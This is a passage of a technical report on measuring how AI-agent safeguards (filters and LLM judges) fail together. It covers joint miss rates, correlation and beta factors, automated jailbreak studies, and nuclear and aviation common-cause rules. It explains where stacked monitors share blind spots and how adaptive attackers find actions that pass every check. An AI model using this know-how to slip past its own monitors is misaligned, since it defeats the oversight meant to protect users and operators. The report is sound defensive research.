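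The method of scoring referrals to a human mattered almost as much as the choice of cases, and changing it altered five of Yang's conclusions. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other safeguard.

| Conclusion about | Referral counts as a stop | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's separate miss rate | 1.4%, far below the other judges | 9.8%, close to the next best judge |
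| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Cases it stops that the three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Comparisons on the second collection in which a filter and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Lenient scoring flattered GPT-5.5 every time. Yang had no data on human reviewers, and an operator who has none should use the strict figures.

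The judges can also change during a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of them, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the substitution was visible only in a field recording which model had answered each call. The older model handled 79% of the dangerous actions in the held-out collection and 32% of those in the first, so a comparison between the collections was partly a comparison between models. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most often, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang therefore dropped the plan and reported the change.

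This judge belongs to both of the worked pairs. Its φ with the filter was close to zero under both versions (0.05 and −0.07), so the change of version does not explain the difference between the pairs. But changing the version can greatly change separate miss rates. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms. When Yang repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model missed 21 and raised 76. In the repeat, which kept the version of each Claude judge fixed, the gap between the filter pairs and the judge pairs was as wide as before. Measurements of separate miss rates therefore go out of date faster than the broad pattern of which safeguards fail together.

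### Why a low correlation does not establish independence

Yang wanted to show that the filter and the judges fail independently, but could not. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the filter missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the filter stopped. The ratio is 1 if the two fail independently. Yang decided in advance that the data had to place the ratio between 0.5 and 2.

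For the filter and the judge in the worked pair, the estimate was 0.86, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. For the filter and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10. Three of the four pairs had so few joint misses that they would have failed the test even with an estimate of exactly 1. All four passed an easier test, which required φ to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed the easier test, and Yang rejected it.

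Pooling the three collections may also hide some correlation. Of the actions the filter missed, the judge in the worked pair also missed only one of 46 in the held-out collection, but six of 21 in the second. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the odds ratio for this pair rose from 0.86 to 2.18. That is not statistically significant, but 2.1 layers may well be too high for actions like those in the second collection, where the filter's pairs counted as 1.66 to 1.82 layers under strict scoring.

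In the first collection the filter and a judge never missed the same action, whichever judge Yang chose. That collection has 129 dangerous actions, and a count of zero leaves room for a fairly high joint miss rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent cases is (1−q)ⁿ. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the q that makes this chance 2.5%:

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

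For 129 cases, q is 2.8%. The better-known rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives 2.3% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

| Dangerous cases with no joint miss | Highest joint miss rate still consistent with the data |
|---|---|
| 129 | 2.8% |
| 560 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 3,700 | 0.10% |
| 37,000 | 0.01% |

The filter missed eight of the 129 actions and the judge caught all eight, so the judge does not miss everything that the filter misses. But if the filter missed 6% of actions and the judge independently missed 10%, there would on average be less than one joint miss in 129 actions. The collection is therefore too small to distinguish independent misses from misses that overlap less, or moderately more, than chance would predict. The full set of 560 had seven joint misses, which is consistent with a joint miss rate anywhere from about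 0.5% to 2.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator would have to label tens of thousands of dangerous actions, and the result would hold only for actions of the same kind.

### Three ways to count a shared failure

Yang's cases were fixed texts, not adapted to get past a particular safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven jailbreak safeguards under automated attacks that adapted to each one. They found that "failing together" can mean three different things under such attacks.

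| Quantity | What the safeguards face | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The same harmful request, with a separate attack on each safeguard | Whether an attacker can obtain the same harmful answers past each safeguard |
| Same input | The identical prompt | Whether the safeguards miss it together |
| Whole stack | An attack on the assembled system | How much gets through the system that the operator runs |

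Two safeguards may both fail on the same harmful request, even though each would have stopped the prompt that got past the other. The overlap in their failures would then be high if measured by behaviour but low if measured by input. Yang's counts measure overlap by input, as does the formula that links φ to the joint miss rate.

To measure the same-behaviour quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They chose a weakly protected model because nobody can measure joint failures among safeguards that almost never fail. They first needed a baseline, so they attacked the model three times with no safeguard present. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, and the average φ between runs was 0.620. Between pairs of safeguards, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model that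 stopped nearly everything. These high values need not reflect weaknesses that the safeguards share, because no pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, which is well within the scatter of the baseline itself.

Much of the agreement came from differences in difficulty between the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment lowered it by 34%. Yang did a similar analysis for the judges of agent actions, and the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored referrals.

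An operator who has measured φ on identical inputs can still use it to calculate the joint miss rate, whatever produced it.

The baseline needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs without safeguards agreed with a φ of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run agreed with the first two at only 0.237 and 0.171, so the apparent result disappeared. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so different outcomes on a few requests could change φ substantially.

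Measuring safeguards on the same inputs can also mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts from the attacks on Vicuna. Two of the safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the model's own answers. Without knowing this, a reader could take the φ as a sign that the two share every weakness. Another two blocked very few prompts. Including the model without any safeguard in the test reveals an idle safeguard, because their results match exactly.

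### When the assembled stack behaves differently

Estimating how well safeguards work together from separate tests of each one assumes that they do not affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this assumption by attacking whole stacks. They tested six safeguards together, leaving out the guard model, which had stopped almost everything on its own. If the only harmful requests to get through were those that every safeguard had missed in separate tests, the stack would have let through 47% of them, but it let through 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the stack was still an improvement, but less than half as much as expected. On Llama 2, the estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

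The gap was wider for false refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard refused each of 60 prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven change what the model receives or how it produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second sample of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, and the assembled stack refused 99.5%.

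When a filter and a judge only read the action, the operator can measure how often both miss the same cases by comparing their separate verdicts. If any layer rewrites its input, adds instructions or alters the model's output, the operator has to test the complete stack, in the order it will run, on both harmful and harmless cases.

### Adversaries who look for joint failures

A more basic objection to all these measurements is that a test set contains only the cases somebody thought to include, while an intelligent adversary can search for an action that passes every check and use it repeatedly. The joint failures that matter may never appear in ordinary use, because the adversary creates them, so on this view a correlation measured on ordinary cases is irrelevant.

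A patient attacker with no special skill could get past both safeguards by trying repeatedly. In Yang's worked pair, 1.25% of the dangerous actions got past both the filter and the judge. If an attacker submitted 100 different actions of the same kind, and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 72%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

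Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend using probability to describe deliberate attacks. Attackers know what they intend to do, but the system's owner does not, so the next successful intrusion is still uncertain to the owner. Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers who find a hole may exploit it intensively, and that a rate for new intrusions then does not apply until somebody closes the hole.

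They also recommend measuring safeguards separately for each category of attack, because attackers control the mix. Suppose 95% of the dangerous actions in a test set are familiar and 5% are of an unusual type. The filter and the judge each miss 5% of the familiar ones and 50% of the unusual ones, independently within each category. Together they miss about 1.5% of the whole set, but they would miss 25% of the actions from an attacker who submits only unusual ones. The operator cannot know the mix in advance, but a table by category shows the highest joint miss rate among the categories tested, though it cannot cover categories nobody has thought of.

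Yang's study cannot answer the objection because nobody adapted the actions to the safeguards. Yang warns that a stack equivalent to nearly two layers in this test may offer much less protection against an attack aimed at the cases its safeguards all miss. The figures are still useful for accidents, such as an agent deleting a live database by mistake, because the agent is not trying to get around its checks.

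Alotaibi and Ahmed can conclude somewhat more because their attacks did adapt. The guard model let through 3% of the attacks by one automated method and 19% by another, even though the second method used about a thirtieth of the search effort. They conclude that a measurement of diversity applies only to the combination of stack, adversary and protected model tested, and that an estimate from a weak adversary is at best an upper limit on diversity. When all seven safeguards protected Llama 2, none of 300 attacks succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed say only that they found no successful attack within their budget, and the bounds for zero joint misses would not apply to an attacker who switched methods. They also tested only two of the many methods an attacker could try, and only in single exchanges with two small models.

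The objection therefore applies mainly to low joint miss rates. If two judges both miss the same 5% of ordinary cases, they are unlikely to do better against a deliberate attacker, who can always fall back on ordinary cases. A low joint miss rate on ordinary cases doesn't show how the judges would perform under deliberate attack, so an operator who expects such attacks needs people to attack the combined safeguards by several methods before relying on them.

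## Combining correlation with severity to estimate risk

To turn a joint miss rate into a risk, the operator multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly harm = demands per year × joint miss rate × harm per failure

With a φ of 0.5, the example filter and judge have a joint miss rate of 5.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Suppose they protect two agents. One tidies folders of test files, and each harmful deletion that gets through wastes about $5 of someone's time. The other can alter a hospital's records. It proposes far fewer dangerous actions, but each one that gets through would cost $500,000 to fix.

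| | Test files | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions per year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harm per failure | $5 | $500,000 |
| Expected yearly harm at φ = 0.5 | $275 | $550,000 |
| Expected yearly harm at φ = 0 | $50 | $100,000 |

Removing the correlation would save the first agent $225 a year and the second $450,000. Even if the layers failed independently (φ = 0), the hospital would still have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. It would lose nothing in most years, but in any given year it would have about an 18% chance of at least one $500,000 failure.

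Exposure is the number of demands in a year multiplied by the harm each would do if nothing stopped it. It is $5,000 for the first agent and $10 million for the second. The operator can calculate exposure before testing any safeguard. If that loss would be tolerable with no safeguards, as $5,000 a year might be, the operator doesn't need to measure φ.

Nuclear engineers have a similar shortcut. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, that assumes a digital safety system always fails and calculates how much this would raise the risk of the whole plant. Bao and colleagues think this can greatly understate the safety of digital systems, and they prefer to estimate the probability of each common-cause failure.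 But they also judge each failure by its effect on the plant, mainly on how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged. Some common-cause failures barely change that frequency, and Bao and colleagues argue that adding diversity against those would waste money.

### When joint misses are too rare to count

The joint miss rate is often the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. If the operator tests 560 dangerous actions and finds no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.66%. For the hospital agent, that would mean a risk of up to $66,000 a year. The operator can label thousands more actions or estimate the joint miss rate from things that are easier to count.

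The common-shock model does the latter. It assumes that on a share q of demands a single cause defeats every safeguard, and that on all other demands the safeguards miss independently. With p₁, p₂ and so on for their miss rates on those other demands,

joint miss rate = q + (1−q) · p₁ · p₂ · …

One such cause is a crash of the server that runs all the checks. If the server is down 1% of the time, q is 0.01. The operator can read this figure from the server's records, even if no dangerous action has yet coincided with a crash. The table assumes that each check misses 10% of dangerous actions when the server is running.

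| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if the server never crashes | Joint miss rate at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

The joint miss rate cannot fall below q, however many checks the operator adds to that server. A third check on a separate server can bring the rate below q, even if it misses half of all dangerous actions. If its misses are independent of everything else, it halves the two-check rate from 1.99% to 0.995%.

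The correlation between the checks is a poor indicator of this floor. With crashes included, each check misses 10.9% of dangerous actions, and φ for any pair is only 0.08. Multiplying the miss rates of five checks as if they were independent gives a joint miss rate of about 0.0015%, but the true rate is about 650 times as high.

The floor holds only if the shared cause is certain to defeat every safeguard. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) mentions the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches all the components but each fails only with some probability. If that probability is one half and the other numbers stay the same, five checks all miss about 0.03% of dangerous actions instead of 1%. A crashed server fits the original assumption. A long, confusing script fits the binomial model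 better because it makes each check more likely to miss without guaranteeing a miss, much like the hard demands in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### The beta factor

Engineers often cannot estimate q directly. In the nuclear industry, Fleming proposed a way round this in 1974, which Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, describes as the most widely adopted model of common-cause failure. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures, β (the Greek letter beta), comes from causes that disable all the units. The rest are independent. For two units that each fail with probability p,

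joint failure probability = βp + ((1−β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The two units fail together with a probability of about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if they were independent. Shared causes account for over 90% of this probability, although they produce only a tenth of each unit's failures. As in the common-shock model, adding units of the same kind cannot reduce the probability that all of them fail together below the first term.

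When two units have the same low failure rate, β is close to φ, which is 0.099 in this example. For plant risk models, *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) derives β as the probability that a shared cause has disabled both units, given that one has failed for an unknown reason. After adding the chance of an independent failure, an engineer who finds one unit broken should put the probability that the other is broken at about 11%, rather than 1%, until a test shows that it works.

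Finding a value for β is difficult. Fleming got 0.133 from operating records of emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants. Most industries have no such records, so many engineers use a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems.

The checklist has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence:

- physical separation
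- diversity
- simplicity and maturity of the design
- analysis of past failures
- procedures
- training
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

The questions include whether the channels (the redundant units) are on separate circuit boards and whether their signal cables follow separate routes. Each favourable answer earns points. The number of points depends on whether the equipment is a logic unit or a sensor or valve, and on its automatic self-tests. More points mean a lower β. A worked example in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses a β of 10% for pressure transmitters and valves, and 1% to 2% for the logic parts.

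The points come from engineering judgement, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues could find no explanation of how they were chosen. They describe another method, which scores the defences and scales the result by a maximum that depends on the organisation's safety culture. The maximum is 10% for a strong culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one, so two companies with identical equipment and defences could get values of β that differ by a factor of three.

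Records of real failures do not fully support the checklist's priorities either. Govardhan Rao examined five years of railway safety events and found that most common-cause failures came from how people operated the systems, whereas the standard concentrates on design. The railway company Alstom had found the standard's values too high, which can force it to add safety features that the actual risk may not justify. Nuclear plants have better data, but Bäckström and colleagues report that the main US database still does not record causes well enough to estimate a separate parameter for each cause.

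None of this transfers easily to AI safeguards. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) applies the method only to hardware-related common-cause failures, and a draft revision (IEC, 2025) also describes it as a method for hardware. *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts a related scoring table to software because too few records of software failures were available. Its hardware table allows β to reach 0.3, but its software table runs from 0.001 to 0.999, so the software result depends almost entirely on the analyst's scores.

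Yang's counts show that a borrowed β can be very inaccurate. For the two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, a β of 0.1, as for valves, gives a joint miss rate of 2.0%. The measured rate was 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. The software table can instead overestimate β. It gives 0.24 for two programs with the worst score for similarity of inputs and the best score for everything else, but Yang's filter and judge read exactly the same text and missed the same actions no more often than chance would predict. Bao and colleagues designed the table for redundant copies of software, not for a pair this different, but the mismatch is still a good reason to replace a scored β with a measured joint miss rate whenever there are enough cases to count.

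The beta factor is also hard to apply when the units have different miss rates, because the analyst has to choose which rate to multiply by β. Suppose a filter misses 20% of demands, a judge misses 5%, and β is 0.3. Using the larger rate gives a shared miss rate of 6%, which is impossible because the judge misses only 5%. Using the smaller rate gives 1.5%, and using the geometric mean of the two rates gives 3%. Bao and colleagues note that some engineers prefer the geometric mean for rates of similar size, but they recommend checking it against the figure from the smaller rate.

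### What an assumed correlation is worth

Some designers of AI safeguards assume a level of correlation instead of counting or scoring. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and estimates how well four of them would stop an attacker who escalates gradually over a long conversation. Drawing on published research, Patil assumes that a filter on the meaning of messages misses 30% of such attacks, a tracker of the conversation's direction 15%, an anomaly detector 20% and human reviewers 5%. Multiplying these gives a combined miss rate of 0.045%.

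Patil recognises that the layers may fail together, and adjusts the figure with a correlation factor ρ (the Greek letter rho) between 0 and 1:

adjusted rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1−ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

At ρ = 0 this gives the product of the layers' miss rates, and at ρ = 1 it gives the worst layer's miss rate. The value at ρ = 1 is too high, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the best layer's miss rate, which here is 5%. The last column of the table corrects this by using the best layer's miss rate instead of the worst layer's.

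| ρ | Figure that Patil reports | Result of Patil's formula | Result with the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | – | 30% | 5% |

The reported figures do not follow from the formula, and the highest, 8.2%, exceeds the reviewers' miss rate on their own. Correcting the arithmetic would not make the estimate reliable, because ρ only marks a position between two extremes and Patil had no data on where real layers lie. An operator who had measured the joint miss rate could calculate ρ from it, but would no longer need ρ to estimate that rate.

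The formula also ignores how the layers connect. Patil gives the reviewers a miss rate of 5% because they catch most of the cases that other layers flag. In the design, the conversation tracker sets how closely a human reviews each exchange, based partly on signals from the anomaly detector. An attack that no automatic layer flags may therefore never reach a reviewer in time. In that case the reviewers add no protection, and the joint miss rate is 0.9%, twenty times the original estimate, even if the three automatic layers fail independently.

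Patil also ran a simulation, but it cannot show which row of the table is right. It tested simplified versions of four layers, with a pattern filter in place of the human reviewers. The layers caught all 40 gradually escalating attacks, but with so few attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8.8%, which is above every figure that Patil reports. Across all 716 attacks, most of them single requests from public benchmarks, no layer flagged 27.1%. The layers flagged another 43.6% but didn't block them, so these attacks would also count as misses if nobody followed up the flags.

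Patil calls ρ an estimate and says that measuring it is essential. Until somebody does, the range is more useful than any single row. The uncertainty matters only if an operator's decision would change somewhere between 0.045% and 8.2%. In that case, the operator needs to test the layers on the same attacks and count how often they fail together.

### When the hardest cases do the most harm

Even an accurate joint miss rate can badly understate the risk if the cases that get through are more harmful than average. Suppose that 90% of the dangerous actions an agent proposes are ordinary and 10% are hard to recognise, and that the hard ones do 20 times as much harm. The filter and the judge miss independently within each group.

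| | Ordinary actions | Hard actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous actions | 90% | 10% |
| Each safeguard misses | 5% | 50% |
| Both miss | 0.25% | 25% |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 20 |
| Contribution to expected harm per dangerous action | 0.002 | 0.500 |

Overall, each safeguard misses 9.5% of dangerous actions, and the average harm of a dangerous action is 2.9. An operator who knew only these averages and assumed independence would calculate an expected harm of 0.095 × 0.095 × 2.9, or about 0.026 per dangerous action. Adding the two groups' contributions gives 0.502, about 19 times as much, even though φ is only 0.21.

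Two errors produce this gap. About 2.7% of dangerous actions get past both safeguards, three times the 0.9% that independence implies. These are also mostly the hard actions, so their average harm is 18.4, or 6.4 times the average for all dangerous actions. Multiplying 3.0 by 6.4 gives the factor of 19. Measuring φ would correct only the first error, which is the smaller one.

The harm equation still holds if "harm per failure" means the average harm of the actions that get through. Multiplying exposure by the joint miss rate instead uses the average harm of all dangerous actions, so it is correct only if harm and difficulty are unrelated. In this example, that method would give 0.079, less than a sixth of the true figure.

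Now suppose the link is reversed, so that the ordinary actions cause a harm of 3.1 each and the hard ones a harm of 1. The average harm is still 2.9, and φ and the joint miss rate are unchanged. But the expected harm per dangerous action is now 0.032, about a sixteenth of what it was. An agent might fit this pattern if its most destructive commands, such as wiping a disk, were also the easiest to recognise. The first pattern is more likely if the worst damage comes from routine-looking changes to live records, like the deletion of "temp2", or from attackers who put more effort into disguising their most harmful requests.

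To find out which pattern applies, the operator can estimate the harm of each test case, sort the cases into severity bands, and calculate the joint miss rate in each band. The most severe band will usually have few cases, so it helps to collect extra ones and then weight each band by how often such actions occur in use. The result can change which improvement is worth making. In the example, halving both safeguards' miss rates on ordinary actions would reduce expected harm by only about 0.3%. Cutting the harm of a hard action from 20 to 2, perhaps by keeping backups, would reduce expected harm by about 90%.

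### What to record for each system

The operator needs five entries for each system before choosing a response.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The number of demands expected in a year, and how the operator estimated it |
| Joint miss rate | The best estimate and its range, and whether it comes from counts or from an assumed q or β |
| Harm | The average harm of the demands that get through, and the worst harm that one failure could plausibly do |
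| Reversibility | How much of the harm the operator could undo, and how quickly |
| Harm and difficulty | The joint miss rate in each band of severity, or a note that nobody has measured it |

The final risk estimate should also be a range. If the range for Yang's filter and judge, about 0.5% to 2.6%, held for the hospital agent, its expected yearly harm would be between $50,000 and $260,000. Reporting only a single figure in the middle would overstate how much the operator knows.

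Reversibility needs its own entry because expected harm does not measure it. A hundred deletions that each cost $1,000 to restore from backup add up to the same harm as one $100,000 loss of records that nobody can recover, but the operator can correct the mistake only in the first case.

If nobody has measured whether harm rises with difficulty, the operator can calculate the expected harm twice, first with the average harm of all dangerous actions and then with the harm of the worst kind. In the example with ordinary and hard actions, the two results are 0.079 and 0.545, and the true figure of 0.502 is close to the higher one.

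## Rules that assign a response to each level of risk

Suppose the operator estimates the hospital agent's expected harm at between $50,000 and $260,000 a year. Someone still has to decide how to respond, and an operator who decides only after seeing the estimate can rationalize accepting almost any risk. Regulators avoid this by setting tiers in advance, which are bands of risk that each have a required response.

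The most detailed rule for common-cause failure is Branch Technical Position (BTP) 7-19. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its ninth revision in May 2024. NRC reviewers use it when a nuclear plant applies to install digital controls, whose redundant channels often run identical software. It shows how a regulator chooses a response to a possible shared failure, though applicants may propose another way of meeting the regulations.

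### Three categories of safety significance

The NRC first sorts systems by whether they are safety-related and whether they perform a safety-significant function. Safety-related equipment is a legal class covering what the plant relies on to survive an accident. A safety-significant function is one whose loss could seriously weaken defence in depth or safety margins, or seriously increase the plant's overall risk.

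| | Performs a safety-significant function | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | High significance | Lower significance |
| Not safety-related | Lower significance | Lowest significance |

The system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency is of high significance. The chiller that cools the control room is also safety-related, but if it fails, the staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down. The NRC therefore expects a less rigorous analysis of the chiller.

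A system's category determines how much evidence the applicant must provide. A system of high significance needs a detailed assessment of its defence in depth and diversity. For a system of lower significance, the applicant may instead rely on the design, the quality of the development process and the operating record, together with an analysis of how the system could fail. For a system of the lowest significance, the applicant need only show that a failure would not harm a safety function or leave the plant in a state that the staff could not reasonably deal with.

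A connection between systems can override the category. If a minor system shares a network or other resources with a major one, the applicant has to assess it by the standard for the major one. By the same principle, if the agent that tidies test files had a login that also opened the hospital's records, the operator would have to treat it as a hospital agent, however little damage it could do to the test files.

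The sorting is less clear in practice than in the table. One critic said in the public comments on the revision that the process was confusing and conflicted with other industry practice. The NRC conceded in its replies that the document used its terms inconsistently.

### The four points and the order of decision

Behind the guidance is a four-point policy that the agency's commissioners approved in 2023. The text is in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control):

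1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much depth as the risk significance of the digital system warrants.
2. The applicant must analyse each possible common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk-informed approach (one that draws on estimates of probability), or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant. If it is significant and the other measures are not shown to be adequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of doing the job.
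4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. The applicant may propose an alternative that is equally safe.

The reviewer first checks whether the applicant has ruled out a common-cause failure. The applicant can do this by building enough diversity into the system, by testing, or by another method that the NRC finds acceptable. Testing has to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, and every path through the program's logic. A simple device with a few switches might pass, but nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so the operator of an AI agent can't rely on testing if a language model judges the agent's actions.

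If prevention fails, the applicant can provide a diverse means of coping with the failure. This may be another automatic system or an action by plant staff, and it may perform a different function, such as a second way of cooling the core. Alternatively, the applicant can assume that the failure happens during an accident and show that the consequences stay within set limits on radiation and damage.

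The remaining route is to calculate the failure's risk significance. The NRC considers that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, although engineers can analyse their effects. In the simplest version of the calculation, the applicant therefore sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and works out how much this increases the frequency of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. If the increase is below one in a million per year for core damage and below one in ten million per year for a large early release, the failure is not risk significant and ordinary design and checking are enough. If the increases are larger, the applicant has to justify the proposed measures, and larger increases require stronger justification.

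Setting the probability to 1 is the nuclear equivalent of calculating exposure. It requires no estimate of φ or β, so mistakes about correlation can't distort the result. But it can badly exaggerate the risk, which was Bao and colleagues' objection to a similar screening method. The NRC lets applicants use a conservative probability below 1 if they give a technical basis for it and examine how much the result depends on it. The result still depends on the accuracy of the plant model, and the NRC warns that some of these models leave out details of the digital equipment or how systems depend on one another.

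*Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes a bug that disabled several redundant controllers at the Turkey Point nuclear plant. The controllers ran the load sequencer, which had to operate whenever the plant needed its emergency diesel generators. Each controller could test itself and was supposed to abandon the test when the generators were needed, but the bug kept it from returning to normal operation. All the controllers were in self-test when the plant called on the generators, fortunately as part of a test rather than in an emergency.

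Under the current guidance, an applicant could not have ruled out this failure by adding more controllers with the same code. Testing would have ruled it out only if it had covered every switch between self-test and normal operation. Manual action might have been an acceptable backup if the staff could act in time and their controls bypassed the faulty equipment. Otherwise, the applicant would have had to calculate the risk assuming that no controller worked.

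The NRC also expects applicants to analyse common-cause failures that make equipment act when it should not. An emergency cooling system that starts only partly, while its indicators show success, may take staff longer to sort out than one that does not start at all. Similarly, if an agent's filter and judge both wrongly block the last step of a database migration, the records may end up in a worse state than if the agent had never started.

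Finally, an applicant may leave a known weakness uncorrected, but must justify doing so. The NRC's example is a large pipe rupture that the staff could prevent because the plant's leak detection system would warn them first, whereas there is no such warning before a database is deleted. To justify leaving the pipes as they are, the applicant would need to analyse those particular pipes, the detector and the procedures.

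### What changed in 2023

In the earlier version of the policy, which Wyman and Johnson reproduce, the third point was much stricter. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function, regardless of the size of the risk.

In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman 2022), to allow risk-informed arguments, including arguments for providing no diverse automatic means of starting a safety function such as emergency cooling. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with edits. The staff had written that an assessment "may" show that a failure is preventable, mitigated or not risk significant. The commissioners changed "may" to "must", so an applicant who wants to do without diversity has to show one of these.

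The case for the change is that diversity costs money and adds complexity, and some shared failures would barely affect the plant's risk. The advantage of the old rule was that it needed no model of the plant's risk, so an applicant could not avoid it by using an optimistic one. The fourth point makes this disagreement less important, because an applicant who successfully argues against a diverse automatic system must normally still give the plant's staff independent displays and manual controls for the most important functions.

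### Aviation: no single failure may be catastrophic

Aviation regulators start from severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effects and allows each class a maximum frequency. (A fifth class, with no effect on safety, has no limit.)

| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen |
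|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in each aircraft's life |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a fleet |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew that can no longer be relied on | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never, in the life of all aircraft of the type |

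The maximum allowed frequency falls from about one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure to one in a billion for a catastrophic one. More severe failures also need more analysis. A review of the design and installation may be enough for a minor failure, but a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed study that combines calculation with engineering judgement.

The second limit on catastrophic failures is that no single failure may cause one, however improbable that failure is. The only exceptions are failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, and the applicant may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

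The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which engineers treat two safeguards as independent and multiply their miss rates unless somebody finds a connection. Where the result could be catastrophic, the aircraft maker has to rule out a connection first, usually by analysing how the design separates and isolates its parts.

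The agent's filter and judge would have trouble meeting this standard. The FAA's examples of common causes include the failure of a sensor that supplies data to several systems, and the filter and the judge similarly both rely on the text of the proposed action. If that text doesn't reveal that "temp2" holds live records, neither check can detect the danger. In Yang's measurements, even 560 dangerous actions were too few to establish that the filter and the judge fail independently. If deleting the records would be catastrophic, an operator following the FAA's rule would therefore have to count the two as one safeguard. If each missed 10% of dangerous actions, a cautious estimate of their joint miss rate would be 10%, not the 1% that independence would imply.

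Aviation also has a rule for safeguards that have failed without anyone noticing. Aircraft makers must eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise limit how long they last. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, one hidden and one obvious, and may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the hidden failure is present a thousandth of the time, the obvious one may happen no more than about once in a million flight hours. If checks reduce the hidden failure to a ten-thousandth of the time, the obvious one may happen ten times as often. For an AI operator, the equivalent of a hidden failure is a filter that has silently stopped running. Testing the filter daily with a harmless dummy action would shorten the time a failure could go unnoticed.

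The NRC and the FAA therefore treat very unlikely catastrophes differently. The NRC now lets a nuclear applicant argue that a shared failure adds too little risk to need a diverse backup, while the FAA requires an aircraft maker to change the design if a single failure would bring down the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

### Military systems: who may accept the risk

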